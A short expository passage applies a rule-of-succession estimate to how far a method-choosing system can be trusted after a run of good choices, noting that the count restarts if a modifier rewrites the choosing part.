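The same calculation can apply to a system that chooses methods. After 20 good choices out of 20, the expected chance that the next one is good is 21/22, or about 95%. After 300 out of 300, it is about 99.7%. The librarian might accept 95%, but the hospital probably should not accept either figure without further checks, since even 99.7% leaves about a 1 in 300 chance that the next choice is bad, and a bad choice could affect every patient.

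The calculation also assumes that the next problem is like the earlier ones and that the part of the system that chooses has not changed. If the modifier rewrites that part, people have to restart the count unless they can show that the rewrite does not change its choices.
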